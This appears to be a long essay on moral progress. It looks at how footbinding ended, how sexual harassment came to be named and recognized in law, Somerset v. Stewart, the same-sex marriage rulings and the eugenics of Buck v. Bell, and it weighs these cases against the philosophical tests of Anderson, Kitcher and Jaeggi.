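A simplified version of their model explains why the change is so sudden. Each player remembers the last twelve partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15 per cent of players insist on the new name and nobody else uses it, a given player has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having met it at least seven times in twelve. If 25 per cent insist on it, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else.

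Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal threshold. Nobody in the experiment cared what the face was called, whereas slaveholders and their opponents cared a great deal about slavery. The players also met at random and faced no organized resistance. In a real society, members of a minority may talk mostly to each other, and their opponents may be just as stubborn. The experiment shows that a minority can overturn a convention, but campaigners can't use it to work out how many supporters they need.

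### Why footbinding ended

For centuries, Chinese mothers bound their young daughters' feet to keep them small, which left many women with pain and difficulty walking. In the 1830s at least half of Chinese women had bound feet. The good at stake was a girl's freedom from deliberate injury. Imperial orders against the practice had failed, but in the cities and on the coast it ended within a generation around 1900.

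In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that footbinding was a convention that no family could safely abandon on its own. Parents believed that a girl with natural feet would not find a husband, so even those who hated the practice continued it. Reformers told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet and explained the advantages of natural feet, but Mackie thinks they succeeded because of a pledge. The Communication Initiative reports that members of natural-foot societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that unbound daughters would have men they could marry. One society, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members.

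Mackie proposed using the same method against female genital cutting in Africa. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal had already come up with a public pledge without having heard of his theory. This makes his account more credible, although it doesn't prove that pledges ended footbinding in China.

Research in the countryside supports an economic explanation instead. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates (2017) draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women to argue that mothers bound girls' feet to make them sit still and spin, weave or do other handwork that the family needed. Melissa Brown, an anthropologist who worked on related research, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that a new road or railway ended the practice in rural areas because it brought factory goods that cost less than handmade ones, so the girls' work lost its value.

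Harvard Gazette's *Unraveling a brutal custom* (2011) reports that women with bound feet did not generally marry into richer families, though they had expected a good marriage. This is weaker evidence against Mackie than it looks, because if nearly every girl had bound feet, binding would not have helped any of them marry into a richer family, but a girl with unbound feet might still have struggled to marry at all.

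The two explanations may each be right about different places, since the pledge societies were strongest in the cities and cheap cloth mattered most in villages. *How moral progress happens*, an essay on the case, concludes that the campaign probably brought the end forward by years or even decades, but that economic change made it close to inevitable. This economic change differed from the kind Inglehart had in mind, however. Village mothers stopped binding their daughters' feet because they no longer had a reason to keep a seven-year-old at the spinning wheel, and they did not need to grow rich or value self-expression first.

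### Recent reversals

Acceptance can also fall in a rich country. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage fell from 71 per cent in 2023 to 68 per cent in May 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent that month. The Pew Research Center found that support for laws protecting transgender people from discrimination fell from 64 per cent in 2022 to 56 per cent in 2025.

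Inglehart always said that falling security would push values backwards, and high inflation in 2022 did make many Americans feel poorer. But a theory based on childhood experience doesn't predict such a rapid change concentrated in one party. The threat theory explains the change better. In 2015, for example, opponents of an antidiscrimination law in Houston portrayed transgender women as a danger to girls in public toilets, and voters rejected the law. In cases like this, the threat theory is compatible with the influence of movements, because a movement taught people to feel threatened.

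### How wealth helps movements

Much of the evidence suggests that wealth and movements change values together. The number of black college students in a Southern city was the best predictor of whether it had sit-ins in 1960. After allowing for other local conditions, Biggs and colleagues estimate that a county with 100 students had a 6 per cent chance of a reported civil rights protest, while one with 25,000 had a 62 per cent chance. Decades later, white people in counties with many graduates were more sympathetic to racial equality. Prosperity had paid for the colleges that supplied protesters, and may have helped create an audience willing to listen to them.

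Wealth explains broad differences between generations and countries better than it explains which goods people recognize, or when. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Switzerland, one of the world's richest and safest countries, did not let women vote in national elections until 1971, twelve years after two-thirds of the men who voted had rejected the idea. Men in the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept refusing to let women vote on cantonal matters until the country's highest court overruled them in 1990.

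## How does legal argument give a good a name and a standing?

Lawyers often win recognition for a good by arguing that a rule people already accept covers it. The constitution of the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden gave the vote to *Landleute*, or people of the canton, which the local men had always taken to mean men. Swiss judges overruled them, holding that the word had to include women because the federal constitution had guaranteed equality between the sexes since 1981.

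In the simplest version of the process, people who have suffered an unnamed injury compare experiences and name it. A lawyer then argues that the injury belongs to a category the law already has, a court agrees, and employers and officials have to act on the ruling. The American campaign against sexual harassment went through all these steps in little more than a decade, though not quite in that order. The good at stake was being able to earn a living without sexual pressure.

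### The meetings at Cornell

Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four, resigned as an administrative assistant at Cornell University because fending off a professor's advances had made her ill. He would pin her against her desk with his body, according to The Nation's *Sexual Harassment Law Was Shaped by the Battles of Black Women*, and the university had refused her a transfer. New York State then denied her unemployment benefits, saying her reasons for leaving were personal.

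Wood took her story to Lin Farley, a former reporter who taught a course at Cornell on women and work. Farley had found little for her students to read on the subject, so she had asked them to talk about their own jobs. She discovered that everyone in the room had left or lost at least one job because of how men behaved, according to Baker's history of the campaign, *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (2005). When Wood described her case, Farley and her colleagues Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné realized that they had all been through something similar and had never told anyone.

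They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. They considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment", according to Erin Blakemore's article for History.com. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release by Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975), contains one of the first printed uses of the phrase. In it, Wood calls pinching, leering and propositions as intolerable as poor lighting or safety hazards. She describes a bad working condition and does not mention discrimination.

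On 4 May 1975, 275 women came to the meeting, and about twenty of them testified. The *New York Times* ran a story that August. Wood lost her appeal for benefits, but the new term, "sexual harassment", helped other women. Journalists could report on it as a single subject, and researchers could count it. In 1980 the federal government surveyed its employees, and 42 per cent of the women said they had experienced it in the previous two years.

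### Did the victims lack a concept?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood the main example in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She thinks Wood suffered from a hermeneutical gap, the lack of a shared concept with which people could understand or report an experience. The gap was unjust because women had not had a fair chance to contribute to the ideas that everyone used. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), Fricker calls this a "maximal" case, in which even the victim can't fully understand her experience. She contrasts Wood with Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. Joe knows that a religious fanatic is stalking him, and almost anyone would understand him, but the police have no box for it on their form.

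Other philosophers object that many victims were more like Joe. In *Two Kinds of Unknowing*, Mason (2011) argues that people without power can understand their own lives and still fail to get a hearing, in which case the ignorance belongs to the people who won't listen. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, Pohlhaus calls this ignorance "willful" when powerful people refuse to use concepts others have worked out. The disagreement matters in practice because people who lack a concept need to talk to one another, whereas people whom officials ignore need a way to make them respond.

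The transcript of the 1975 meeting, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work*, contains evidence for both views. Kate Harps, a secretary, had thought something was wrong with her and how she dealt with her boss, and was only beginning to feel that the fault lay elsewhere. An employer had attacked another woman when she was about sixteen. She told nobody for two years, partly because she blamed herself and partly because she expected nobody to believe her.

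Connie Korbel, who had waited tables, understood her boss very well. So did the bartenders, who used to pretend that a car wouldn't start so she could get away from him at closing time. She had played "that game", as she called it, for years, but said she had only just realized, listening to Farley, that she couldn't remember a job without it. She had understood each incident but hadn't seen them as one problem that other women shared.

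Harps's story also shows why a name was not enough. Cornell's personnel director asked Harps whether her boss was touching her. He wasn't, but he was criticizing her typing and her clothes because she had stopped going out with him. The director's existing idea of sexual misconduct was too narrow to include what had happened to Harps.

Fricker accepts that groups often have concepts that outsiders lack, and thinks her theory always allowed for this. She points out that within a couple of years feminists could name sexual harassment easily while employers still could not. Her reply is fair for the late 1970s, but the dates of the first lawsuits are harder for her to explain. A judge ruled on one in August 1974, eight months before the press release. The woman who brought it already thought that her boss had wronged her and that the law should do something about it.

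### Finding a category

The women who sued relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Between 1974 and 1976 six federal trial courts ruled on whether the law covered sexual harassment, and five decided it did not. A judge in Arizona thought the supervisor had merely been satisfying "a personal urge". He added that employers could be sure of avoiding such claims only if their employees were asexual.

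Three of the six women were black, and Baker thinks this helped them recognize a form of discrimination that the judges missed. Paulette Barnes and Diane Williams worked for federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination. They knew that courts had begun to treat racial abuse at work as a violation of Title VII and thought the same reasoning applied to sexual demands. Baker therefore rejects the popular view that one lawyer, Catharine MacKinnon, created the legal claim.

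But MacKinnon worked out the argument most fully. While at Yale, she answered a letter from Sauvigné asking women in the law about such cases, and in 1979 she published *Sexual Harassment of Working Women*. Her definition of harassment, as quoted by Gender Equalities at 50, a history project at the University of Edinburgh, covers unwanted sexual demands within "a relationship of unequal power". A woman could already sue a man for assault, but MacKinnon thought such a suit treated the injury as a private matter between two people. She wanted the law to recognize that men could harass women because men held most of the jobs with power over others.

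The Kirkus review of *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* explains that MacKinnon argued from two theories of discrimination. On the "differences" theory, employers must treat women as they treat men unless a real sexual difference justifies treating them differently. A boss who demands sex only from his female employees plainly breaks this rule. On the "inequality" theory, a practice is discriminatory if it systematically keeps one sex in a worse position. The second theory is closer to what MacKinnon thought was wrong with harassment, but the first was easier for a judge to accept.

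In July 1977 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Barnes, whose supervisor had allegedly abolished her job because she would not sleep with him. Judge Spottswood Robinson, a former leading civil rights lawyer, reasoned, in line with the differences theory, that nobody would have made the demand of her "but for her womanhood". MacKinnon's father, George, was another of the judges and agreed with the result.

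Women in mines and on building sites faced a different problem, because their male colleagues mostly wanted them to leave and used sex as one way to drive them out. In Kentucky, for example, male miners stripped Frieda Myers and covered her with grease. Women like her pressed regulators to deal with abusive workplaces as well as with bosses who traded jobs for sex. In 1980 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, issued guidelines covering both. Its head, Eleanor Holmes Norton, had worked with Wood's group as New York City's commissioner of human rights.

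### Mechelle Vinson's case

Mechelle Vinson became a trainee teller at a Washington bank in 1974. She testified that the branch manager, Sidney Taylor, pressed her for sex, and that she gave in because she feared losing her job. She estimated that they had intercourse 40 or 50 times over several years, and said he had raped her on several occasions. Taylor denied all of it. The trial judge did not decide who was telling the truth, but found that any sexual relationship had been voluntary and had nothing to do with her promotions, which everyone agreed she had earned.

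The bank based its main argument on those promotions. It claimed that Title VII protected workers only from economic loss, and that Vinson had lost no pay or advancement because of what she said Taylor did. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Meritor Savings Bank, FSB v. Vinson et al* (1986). Justice William Rehnquist, a conservative, wrote the main opinion. He began with the words of the statute, which covers the "terms, conditions, or privileges" of a job and is not limited to money.

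Rehnquist also relied on earlier cases about other groups. In 1971 an appeals court had allowed a Hispanic worker to complain that her employer gave Hispanic customers worse service, because this could make her own workplace unbearable. Other courts had applied the idea to abuse over race, religion and national origin. Rehnquist found no basis in Title VII for treating sex differently. He also cited the EEOC's guidelines, which judges may use as informed guidance but need not follow. Each step of his argument relied on something that courts, Congress or an agency had already accepted.

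The racial cases gave the justices little help with the question of consent. People rarely consent to racial abuse, but Vinson had agreed to have sex with Taylor, at least some of the time. The justices held that the trial judge should have asked whether she welcomed his advances, not whether she submitted voluntarily. The ruling recognized what Farley had told the meeting in Ithaca eleven years earlier, that a woman may give in to a demand she hates because she needs the job.

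The ruling was narrower than many feminists wanted. The justices held that harassment breaks the law only if it is severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive workplace. They allowed evidence about a woman's clothes and conversation because they thought it could show whether she had welcomed the advances. They also declined to say exactly when an employer is liable for a supervisor's conduct. But they doubted the bank's claim that Vinson should have used its complaints procedure, since it apparently required her to complain first to Taylor.

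In 1998 the court gave employers a partial defence. If a supervisor has harassed someone but not dismissed, demoted or otherwise formally punished her, the employer can avoid liability by showing both that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that she unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. Companies therefore had good reason to set up complaints systems and train their staff, and most large ones did.

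These measures did not always help. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev followed 805 companies over 32 years and reported in 2019 that the number of women managers tended to fall after a company introduced a grievance procedure. It rose after companies trained managers to notice trouble and step in. This number is an indirect sign of harassment, chosen because women often quit after being harassed. But the findings suggest that a company can satisfy a court without making its offices much safer.

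### Somerset v. Stewart

In the case of James Somerset, a lawyer won by showing that an old category did not apply. Charles Stewart, a customs official, had bought Somerset in Virginia and brought him to England in 1769. Somerset left him two years later. Stewart had him seized and put in irons on a ship bound for Jamaica, where the captain was to sell him. Somerset's godparents went to court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that requires a captor to justify holding a prisoner.

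One of Somerset's lawyers, Francis Hargrave, argued that English law had recognized only one kind of bondage, the villeinage of medieval serfs. A lord who claimed a villein had to show that the man's ancestors had been villeins for as long as anyone could remember, and nobody could show that about a man newly arrived from Virginia. Villeinage had also died out. Hargrave concluded that only Parliament could introduce slavery into England.

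Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, tried to avoid a ruling by encouraging the parties to settle. When they would not, he ruled on 22 June 1772 that slavery was so "odious" that only positive law, law that someone has laid down, could support it. He knew of no law that allowed a master to seize a slave in England and send him abroad, so Somerset went free.

Mansfield did not abolish slavery in England or in the colonies. He later insisted that he had decided only that a master could not force a slave to leave the country. He confirmed in his will the freedom of Dido Belle, his great-niece, whose mother had been a slave. In 1827 another English judge ruled that Grace Jones, who had lived in England and then gone back to Antigua with her mistress, was still a slave there.

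Many people thought that Mansfield had gone much further, and some acted on that belief. Joseph Knight, a slave in Scotland, read about the case in a newspaper and tried to leave his master. In 1778 Scotland's highest civil court ruled in his favour and refused to recognize slavery at all. A Virginia slaveholder who advertised for a runaway in 1774 guessed that the man was heading for Britain because of Mansfield's ruling. But the argument that won the case was seriously limited, because Hargrave presented slavery as foreign to the law of England, which gave a judge no reason to interfere with it where local law allowed it.

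### Same-sex marriage

In 1970 Jack Baker and Michael McConnell applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis. Minnesota's highest court ruled against them, and in 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in one sentence, finding no substantial federal question. The next year Kentucky's highest court told two women that they were incapable of marrying, even though no statute stopped them, because "marriage" meant the union of a man and a woman. The judges treated the claim as a mistake about a word, much as the judge in Arizona had treated harassment as a private matter.

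Lawyers argued for same-sex marriage under several legal categories. In Hawaii in 1993, they persuaded judges that the state might be discriminating by sex, since it would let a man marry a woman but would not let a woman do so. Elsewhere they relied on *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 case in which the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage. In 2004, Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriages, after its highest court ruled that it must.

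Jim Obergefell and John Arthur lived in Ohio. In 2013, when Arthur was dying of a disease that had paralysed him, they flew to Maryland and married inside the plane. Ohio officials would not name Obergefell as the surviving spouse on Arthur's death certificate, so Obergefell sued. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in his case and several others, that every state must license and recognize same-sex marriages.

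The justices disagreed about whether the couples were asking for something new. Justice Anthony Kennedy, for the majority, pointed out that the judges in *Loving* had asked about the right to marry, not a right to interracial marriage, and had found no good reason to exclude some couples. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the couples wanted to change what marriage was. The good could be described generally as marriage, an old good that the couples wanted only to share in, or specifically as same-sex marriage, which no American state had recognized twelve years before. Both descriptions were accurate, but the choice between them could decide the case.

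### Do rulings change minds?

The Court was following public opinion when it ruled in 2015, since Gallup had found 60 per cent support for same-sex marriage the month before. But in 1968, a year after *Loving*, only 20 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and a majority did not approve until the 1990s. So judges can recognize a good decades before most people do, and such a ruling doesn't quickly change public opinion.

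Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Afterwards people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. In a separate experiment before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck told some participants that the Court was likely to decide in favour. Those participants thought public support was higher and viewed same-sex marriage more favourably themselves. The survey is better evidence of the ruling's effect, although it can't rule out lasting changes that came more slowly.

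A change in what people think others believe can still affect behaviour, as Bursztyn found among married men in Riyadh. In 2015 the information about public opinion came from a court rather than a researcher.

Eugene Ofosu and colleagues studied how private antigay bias changed between 2005 and 2016. They used about a million responses from visitors to a research website, including a test of how quickly people associate gay people with good or bad words. Bias was already falling in most places, and it fell roughly twice as fast after a state legalized same-sex marriage. But in the 15 states where same-sex marriage became legal only because of the Supreme Court's ruling, bias rose afterwards.

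Ofosu and colleagues suggest that people learn from a local law what their neighbours think, while a ruling from Washington may provoke resentment. The claim about local laws is doubtful, because many of the "local" changes came from judges, including federal ones, against the wishes of state governments. The website's visitors were also volunteers, and the mix of people who took the test in Alabama may have changed after the ruling. Benjamin Bishin and colleagues looked for a backlash in experiments and in surveys around the Supreme Court's 2013 decisions on same-sex marriage, and found none.

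### What courts can do alone

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts rarely produce much social change without help. Judges can't move far from existing law, they depend on politicians' support, and they have no staff or budget to carry out their orders. His main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, which had hardly changed Southern schools by 1964. Then Congress threatened to withhold money from segregated schools, and by the early 1970s about nine in ten black children in the South went to school with white children.

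Rosenberg's theory fits sexual harassment fairly well. Congress had already passed Title VII, and the EEOC issued its guidelines six years before the Supreme Court ruled. But the appeals court ruled for Barnes before the guidelines existed, so the judges did more than approve what officials had already done.

Michael McCann, another political scientist, thinks Rosenberg looks for the effects in the wrong place. McCann studied women who campaigned in the 1980s for equal pay for jobs of comparable worth. Judges mostly ruled against them, but the lawsuits brought publicity and recruits, and gave underpaid women a way to describe their grievance. The women who lost harassment cases in the mid-1970s had a similar influence. Baker notes that journalists, lawyers and feminists widely discussed all six early cases.

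The legal historian Michael Klarman argues that rulings can also strengthen the opposition. In his account, *Brown* drove white Southern voters towards hard-line segregationists such as Bull Connor, Birmingham's police commissioner. Connor's use of dogs and fire hoses against protesters then turned Northern opinion against segregation, so *Brown* contributed to civil rights laws in a way the justices never intended. After the Massachusetts ruling on same-sex marriage, 13 states added bans to their constitutions in 2004 alone. In 2010 Iowa's voters removed three of the judges who had legalized same-sex marriage there.

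Klarman still thinks the lawsuits probably helped same-sex couples on balance. National polling supports his view. Although organized opponents fought back, Gallup found that approval of same-sex marriage rose from 42 per cent in 2004 to 60 per cent in 2015, while many of the bans were in force. But couples in states with new constitutional bans had to wait years longer to marry.

Courts can also withdraw a right they have recognized. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion because it did not consider the right deeply rooted in American history. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should also reconsider *Obergefell*, its same-sex marriage ruling. Congress responded that December with the Respect for Marriage Act. If the Court overruled *Obergefell*, the act would still require states to recognize same-sex marriages from elsewhere, but states could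 stop issuing licences themselves. In 2025 legislators in several states called for the ruling to be overturned. That November the justices declined to hear an appeal seeking the same result from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk who had refused licences to same-sex couples.

### What the old category leaves out

A lawyer who presents a new good as an old one has to emphasize what the two have in common. Some gay activists saw the danger in this long before *Obergefell*. In 1989 Paula Ettelbrick, the legal director of a gay rights organization, argued that a campaign for marriage would win acceptance for gay couples who resembled married straight ones and leave other kinds of family worse off. Kennedy's opinion did little to reassure people who shared her view. He wrote that the couples hoped not to be "condemned to live in loneliness", which implied that loneliness was the alternative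 to marriage. Thousands of couples, however, wanted the existing institution of marriage.

Green (2018) argues in *Was Sexual Harassment Law a Mistake?* that judges have turned sexual harassment from a problem of whole workplaces into a series of disputes between one harasser and one victim. Vinson tried to show that Taylor had groped other women at the bank, and two of them testified that he had, but the trial judge would not let her present the full pattern as part of her main case. The appeals court thought this was wrong, but the Supreme Court did not address it. Since 1993 a woman has also had to show that she personally found her workplace abusive, which makes it harder for a group to sue together.

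Green thinks this affects the remedies as well as the trials. If the problem is one man's behaviour, a company can dismiss him and send everyone else on a training course. It doesn't have to ask why nearly all its managers are men, or why people advance by laughing at their jokes. These questions would have come up under MacKinnon's inequality theory, but the courts had mostly accepted the differences theory.

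That theory also has a gap, which Judge Robinson noticed in 1977, because a bisexual boss who demanded sex from both men and women would not be treating them differently. In 2000 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Steven and Karen Holman, a married couple who worked for Indiana's transport department. They said that the same supervisor had pressed each of them for sex and punished them for refusing. The court dismissed their Title VII claims because he had allegedly harassed them both.

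France put sexual harassment in a different legal category, which left different gaps in the law. In 1992 it made harassment a crime, defined as abusing authority to obtain sexual favours. The law applied regardless of the victim's sex, but it did not cover harassment by a colleague of equal rank until 2002.

Wood's comparison with bad lighting would have applied to the Holmans, because an employer should repair the lights no matter who works under them. But American workers can't sue their employers under the federal workplace safety law, which government inspectors enforce, while Title VII let a woman bring the case herself.

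## How can a society tell a newly recognized good from a mistake?

Lawsuits, campaigns, stories and experiments in living have also spread causes that most people now consider disastrous. *The Birth of a Nation*, for example, helped revive the Ku Klux Klan. The eugenics movement used all four, and in the early twentieth century many educated people in Europe and America saw its victories as moral progress.

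### The eugenics movement

Francis Galton, an English scientist, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of a population's inherited qualities. His followers promoted healthy heredity as a good. They argued that people owed it to future generations and that earlier moralists had overlooked this duty. Some wanted healthy people to have more children, while others wanted to stop people they considered unfit from having any.

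The eugenics movement had supporters on the left and the right. In the United States, the Eugenics Record Office, founded in 1910, sent fieldworkers to collect family histories, and its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, drafted a model sterilization law for states to copy. From 1920 campaigners held "fitter family" contests at state fairs, where doctors examined whole families and gave medals to the best. The American Eugenics Society offered clergymen prizes for sermons on eugenics.

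Eugenicists also told stories. Late in life Galton wrote a novel about a country where people had to pass an examination in heredity, but he could not get it published. The film *The Black Stork* (1917) reached a much larger audience. It starred Harry Haiselden, a Chicago surgeon who had become famous for letting a disabled baby die when an operation might have saved him. In the film, a mother has a vision of the miserable, criminal life ahead of her disabled newborn and accepts the doctor's decision not to operate.

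The trials began in 1899, when Harry Sharp, the doctor at an Indiana reformatory, started performing vasectomies on inmates. He reported that the men became healthier and calmer, and in 1907 Indiana passed the world's first compulsory sterilization law. California's institutions had sterilized about 6,000 people by 1929. Two campaigners, E. S. Gosney and Paul Popenoe, studied the results and reported that relatives, doctors and parole officers approved.

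### *Buck v. Bell*

Virginia passed a sterilization law in 1924. Courts had struck down similar laws in several other states, so officials arranged a test case. They chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen and lived in the state's Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded. Her foster parents had sent her away after she became pregnant; she said their nephew had raped her. Her mother was already at the Colony. A social worker testified that Carrie's baby, then a few months old, had "a look about it that is not quite normal".

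The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Carrie's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had served on the Colony's board and was a friend of the Colony's lawyer. Whitehead called no witnesses. Laughlin gave written evidence that Carrie's supposed feeble-mindedness was hereditary, though he had never met her.

In May 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes extended an accepted principle to a new case, as lawyers for better causes have done. The Court had allowed compulsory vaccination in 1905, and he thought the same principle covered cutting a woman's Fallopian tubes. He wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" and described sterilization as a lesser sacrifice, "often not felt to be such by those concerned".

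John Bell, the Colony's superintendent, sterilized Carrie Buck that October. Her daughter made the honour roll at school before dying at eight. In 1928 the Colony also sterilized Carrie's sister Doris, who was told the operation was for appendicitis. Doris and her husband tried for years to have children, and she learned the truth only about fifty years later. American institutions sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. Nazi Germany, which in 1933 passed a law resembling Laughlin's model, sterilized about 400,000.

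Eugenicists were wrong about many facts, and they also weighed goods wrongly. Most people still think it is good for children to be born healthy, but eugenicists ranked this good above a person's say over her own body and gave little weight to the wishes of anyone they called unfit. A useful test would have to detect those errors as well as the factual ones, preferably before forced sterilization began.

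### Anderson's test

Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that people learned something when they came to believe in a right not to be enslaved. Answering that they learned because they came to agree with us would beg the question, so she looks at how the change came about. In her view, a change in belief probably counts as learning if it came from reducing bias or from a fair experiment in living.

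In her interview for the Prindle Institute, Anderson compares methods of reducing moral bias to a double-blind drug trial, in which neither doctors nor patients know who received the real drug. The results can still be wrong, but they deserve more confidence than results that wishful thinking could have affected.

Anderson trusts philosophers' thought experiments much less. In one, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that people grow from seeds that drift through the window and take root in the carpet, and asks whether a householder may vacuum them up. Anderson replies that a society where people reproduced that way would be so different from ours that we can't tell what rules would make sense there. People often regret carefully considered real decisions, so she thinks their judgments about imaginary ones are even less reliable.

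Eugenics fails both parts of Anderson's test. The people who judged Carrie Buck unfit ran the institution that held her or wrote the laws it followed, and she had no way to make them answer her through what Anderson calls contention. In California, advocates of sterilization evaluated the programme themselves and counted officials' approval as a sign of success. Anyone could have noticed these faults in 1927 without knowing any genetics.

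But failing the test doesn't prove that a change is wrong. Frederick the Great abolished torture in Prussia by decree, and few people would now call that a mistake, though no victim of torture had any power over him. The test also gives little guidance about people who can't take part. Eugenicists claimed to speak for children who did not yet exist and so couldn't go on strike or say how an experiment turned out. Anderson could reply that the patients did exist, and that nobody had let them help design or judge the programme.

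### Kitcher's ideal conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a test that includes future people. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes his view that early humans invented morality, which he calls a "social technology", because their limited sympathy for one another caused trouble. He thinks moral progress consists in overcoming problems rather than discovering truths that exist independently of human minds. In his view, people do this best by talking the problems over, as members of a small band might have done at the end of the day.

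*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) sets out how the conversation would work. Everyone a decision might affect takes part. They have the best available information, sympathize with one another and treat one another as equals. Someone complains about a situation, and the others decide whether it is urgent. They then propose and try out solutions until they find one that everybody could live with. Kitcher doesn't expect it to be everyone's favourite, since people's wishes conflict. A change counts as progress if people in later conversations of the same kind would keep it.

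Better information would have exposed many of the eugenicists' errors. Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 100, and only people with two copies of a certain gene have it. The gene's frequency, *q*, is then 10 per cent, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. About 18 people in 100 carry one copy and are healthy. If nobody with the condition has children, the gene's frequency falls to *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. It would take about 22 generations to reduce the condition to 1 person in 1,000, and 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to reduce it to 1 in 10,000.

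The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. He still supported eugenics but concluded that it needed a faster method. The information had corrected his view of the means but had not changed his goal. A government that understood genetics perfectly could still sterilize people with a disease that really was hereditary.

Kitcher's other conditions are therefore essential. Holmes was not writing as an equal when he described people who "sap the strength of the State". If Carrie Buck had taken part in the conversation, she could have refused terms she found intolerable.

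### Exclusion and false consciousness

Kitcher identifies two main obstacles to such conversations. One is exclusion, in which others ignore people's complaints or never let them speak. Virginia excluded Carrie Buck by giving her a lawyer who worked toward the other side's aims, and it excluded Doris Buck by lying to her.

He calls the other obstacle false consciousness. It arises when a community reserves certain ideals of how to live for some of its members, although others could live by them successfully, and at least some of the people excluded agree that the ideals are not for them. In the extreme case everyone agrees, so nobody complains. Kitcher's main example is women who accepted that only men should have careers and public lives.

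The eugenic version concerned parenthood and sometimes a disabled person's claim to live. In 1915 Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer, defended Haiselden in *The New Republic* and proposed that juries of doctors decide which disabled babies to save. If she had represented disabled people in Kitcher's conversation, she would have argued for letting some of them die. Her agreement alone doesn't show whether she had absorbed a prejudice against people like herself or simply drew the line somewhere else.

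Kitcher proposes that societies review such restrictions from time to time, even if nobody objects to them. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* questions whether his theory can justify these reviews. If progress is only whatever the right conversation produces, and nobody has complained, there is no problem to discuss. Pointing out that people acquired a belief under oppression doesn't help, since they might have kept it after a free discussion. The definition of false consciousness also requires us to judge that people could succeed at a life they have never tried, so it already relies on some idea of what would be good for them.

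Nobody can assemble everyone for every decision, so Kitcher suggests that a person deliberating alone should try to follow the course the conversation would have taken. Holmes did part of this when he wrote about how sterilized people felt, and he got it wrong. Anderson's doubts about imaginary cases apply here too. Kitcher's test easily identifies *Buck v. Bell* as a mistake if the Bucks themselves speak, but much less reliably if a judge imagines what they would say.

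### Jaeggi on learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi judges change by whether a society is learning to solve its problems. In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) argues that progress does not head towards a known goal. The inventor of the telephone was not trying to build a smartphone. People solve the problem in front of them, then work on the new problems their solution creates. She thinks social change works the same way, and that we find out what is good by making progress rather than the other way round.

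For Jaeggi, a change counts as progress only if it involves learning. If she woke up one morning able to fly, she says, it would be odd to congratulate her on her progress, because she would not have learned anything. Fixing an immediate problem isn't enough either. A farming society that runs out of food in a drought has what she calls a first-order problem. If droughts keep coming and it still doesn't build granaries, it has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from responding. Progress means overcoming second-order problems, or "learning to learn". Regression means that something blocks or reverses learning.

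Virginia's officials learned in a limited sense. They studied the court decisions against earlier sterilization laws and wrote a new one that gave patients a hearing and a right of appeal. Jaeggi's distinction explains why this wasn't progress. The officials got better at defending the programme, but not at discovering that it was wrong. The hearing might have corrected them, but it was a sham. They also treated poverty and births outside marriage as signs of bad heredity, so the lives of poor families seemed to confirm the theory whatever the real cause of their troubles.

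Eugenicists would have told this history differently. They thought sentimentality and religion had blocked learning, and that they were the first people with the courage to apply biology to society. To reject their version, we have to decide which side was facing reality.

### Does "learning" assume the answer?

Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, argues that Jaeggi can't tell a newly recognized good from a mistake by looking at the process alone. To learn biology is to acquire beliefs that are true by the best available standards. Likewise, we call the acceptance of women's rights learning because we already think women are entitled to them. "Bias" and "self-deception" also assume a standard of truth, since a person corrects a bias by getting closer to the truth. Opponents of immigration also say they have learned from experience. Fuerstein thinks they are wrong because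 of their factual and moral views, not because they failed to go through some process.

*Trust the Process* (2025) makes a similar objection with a more extreme case. In January 1942 senior Nazi officials met at Wannsee, outside Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and they drew on experience to solve what they regarded as a problem. Jaeggi could answer that this was the narrow kind of learning and that their ideology prevented any other kind. That seems right, but it is hard to explain what the ideology prevented them from learning without mentioning that Jews were their equals.

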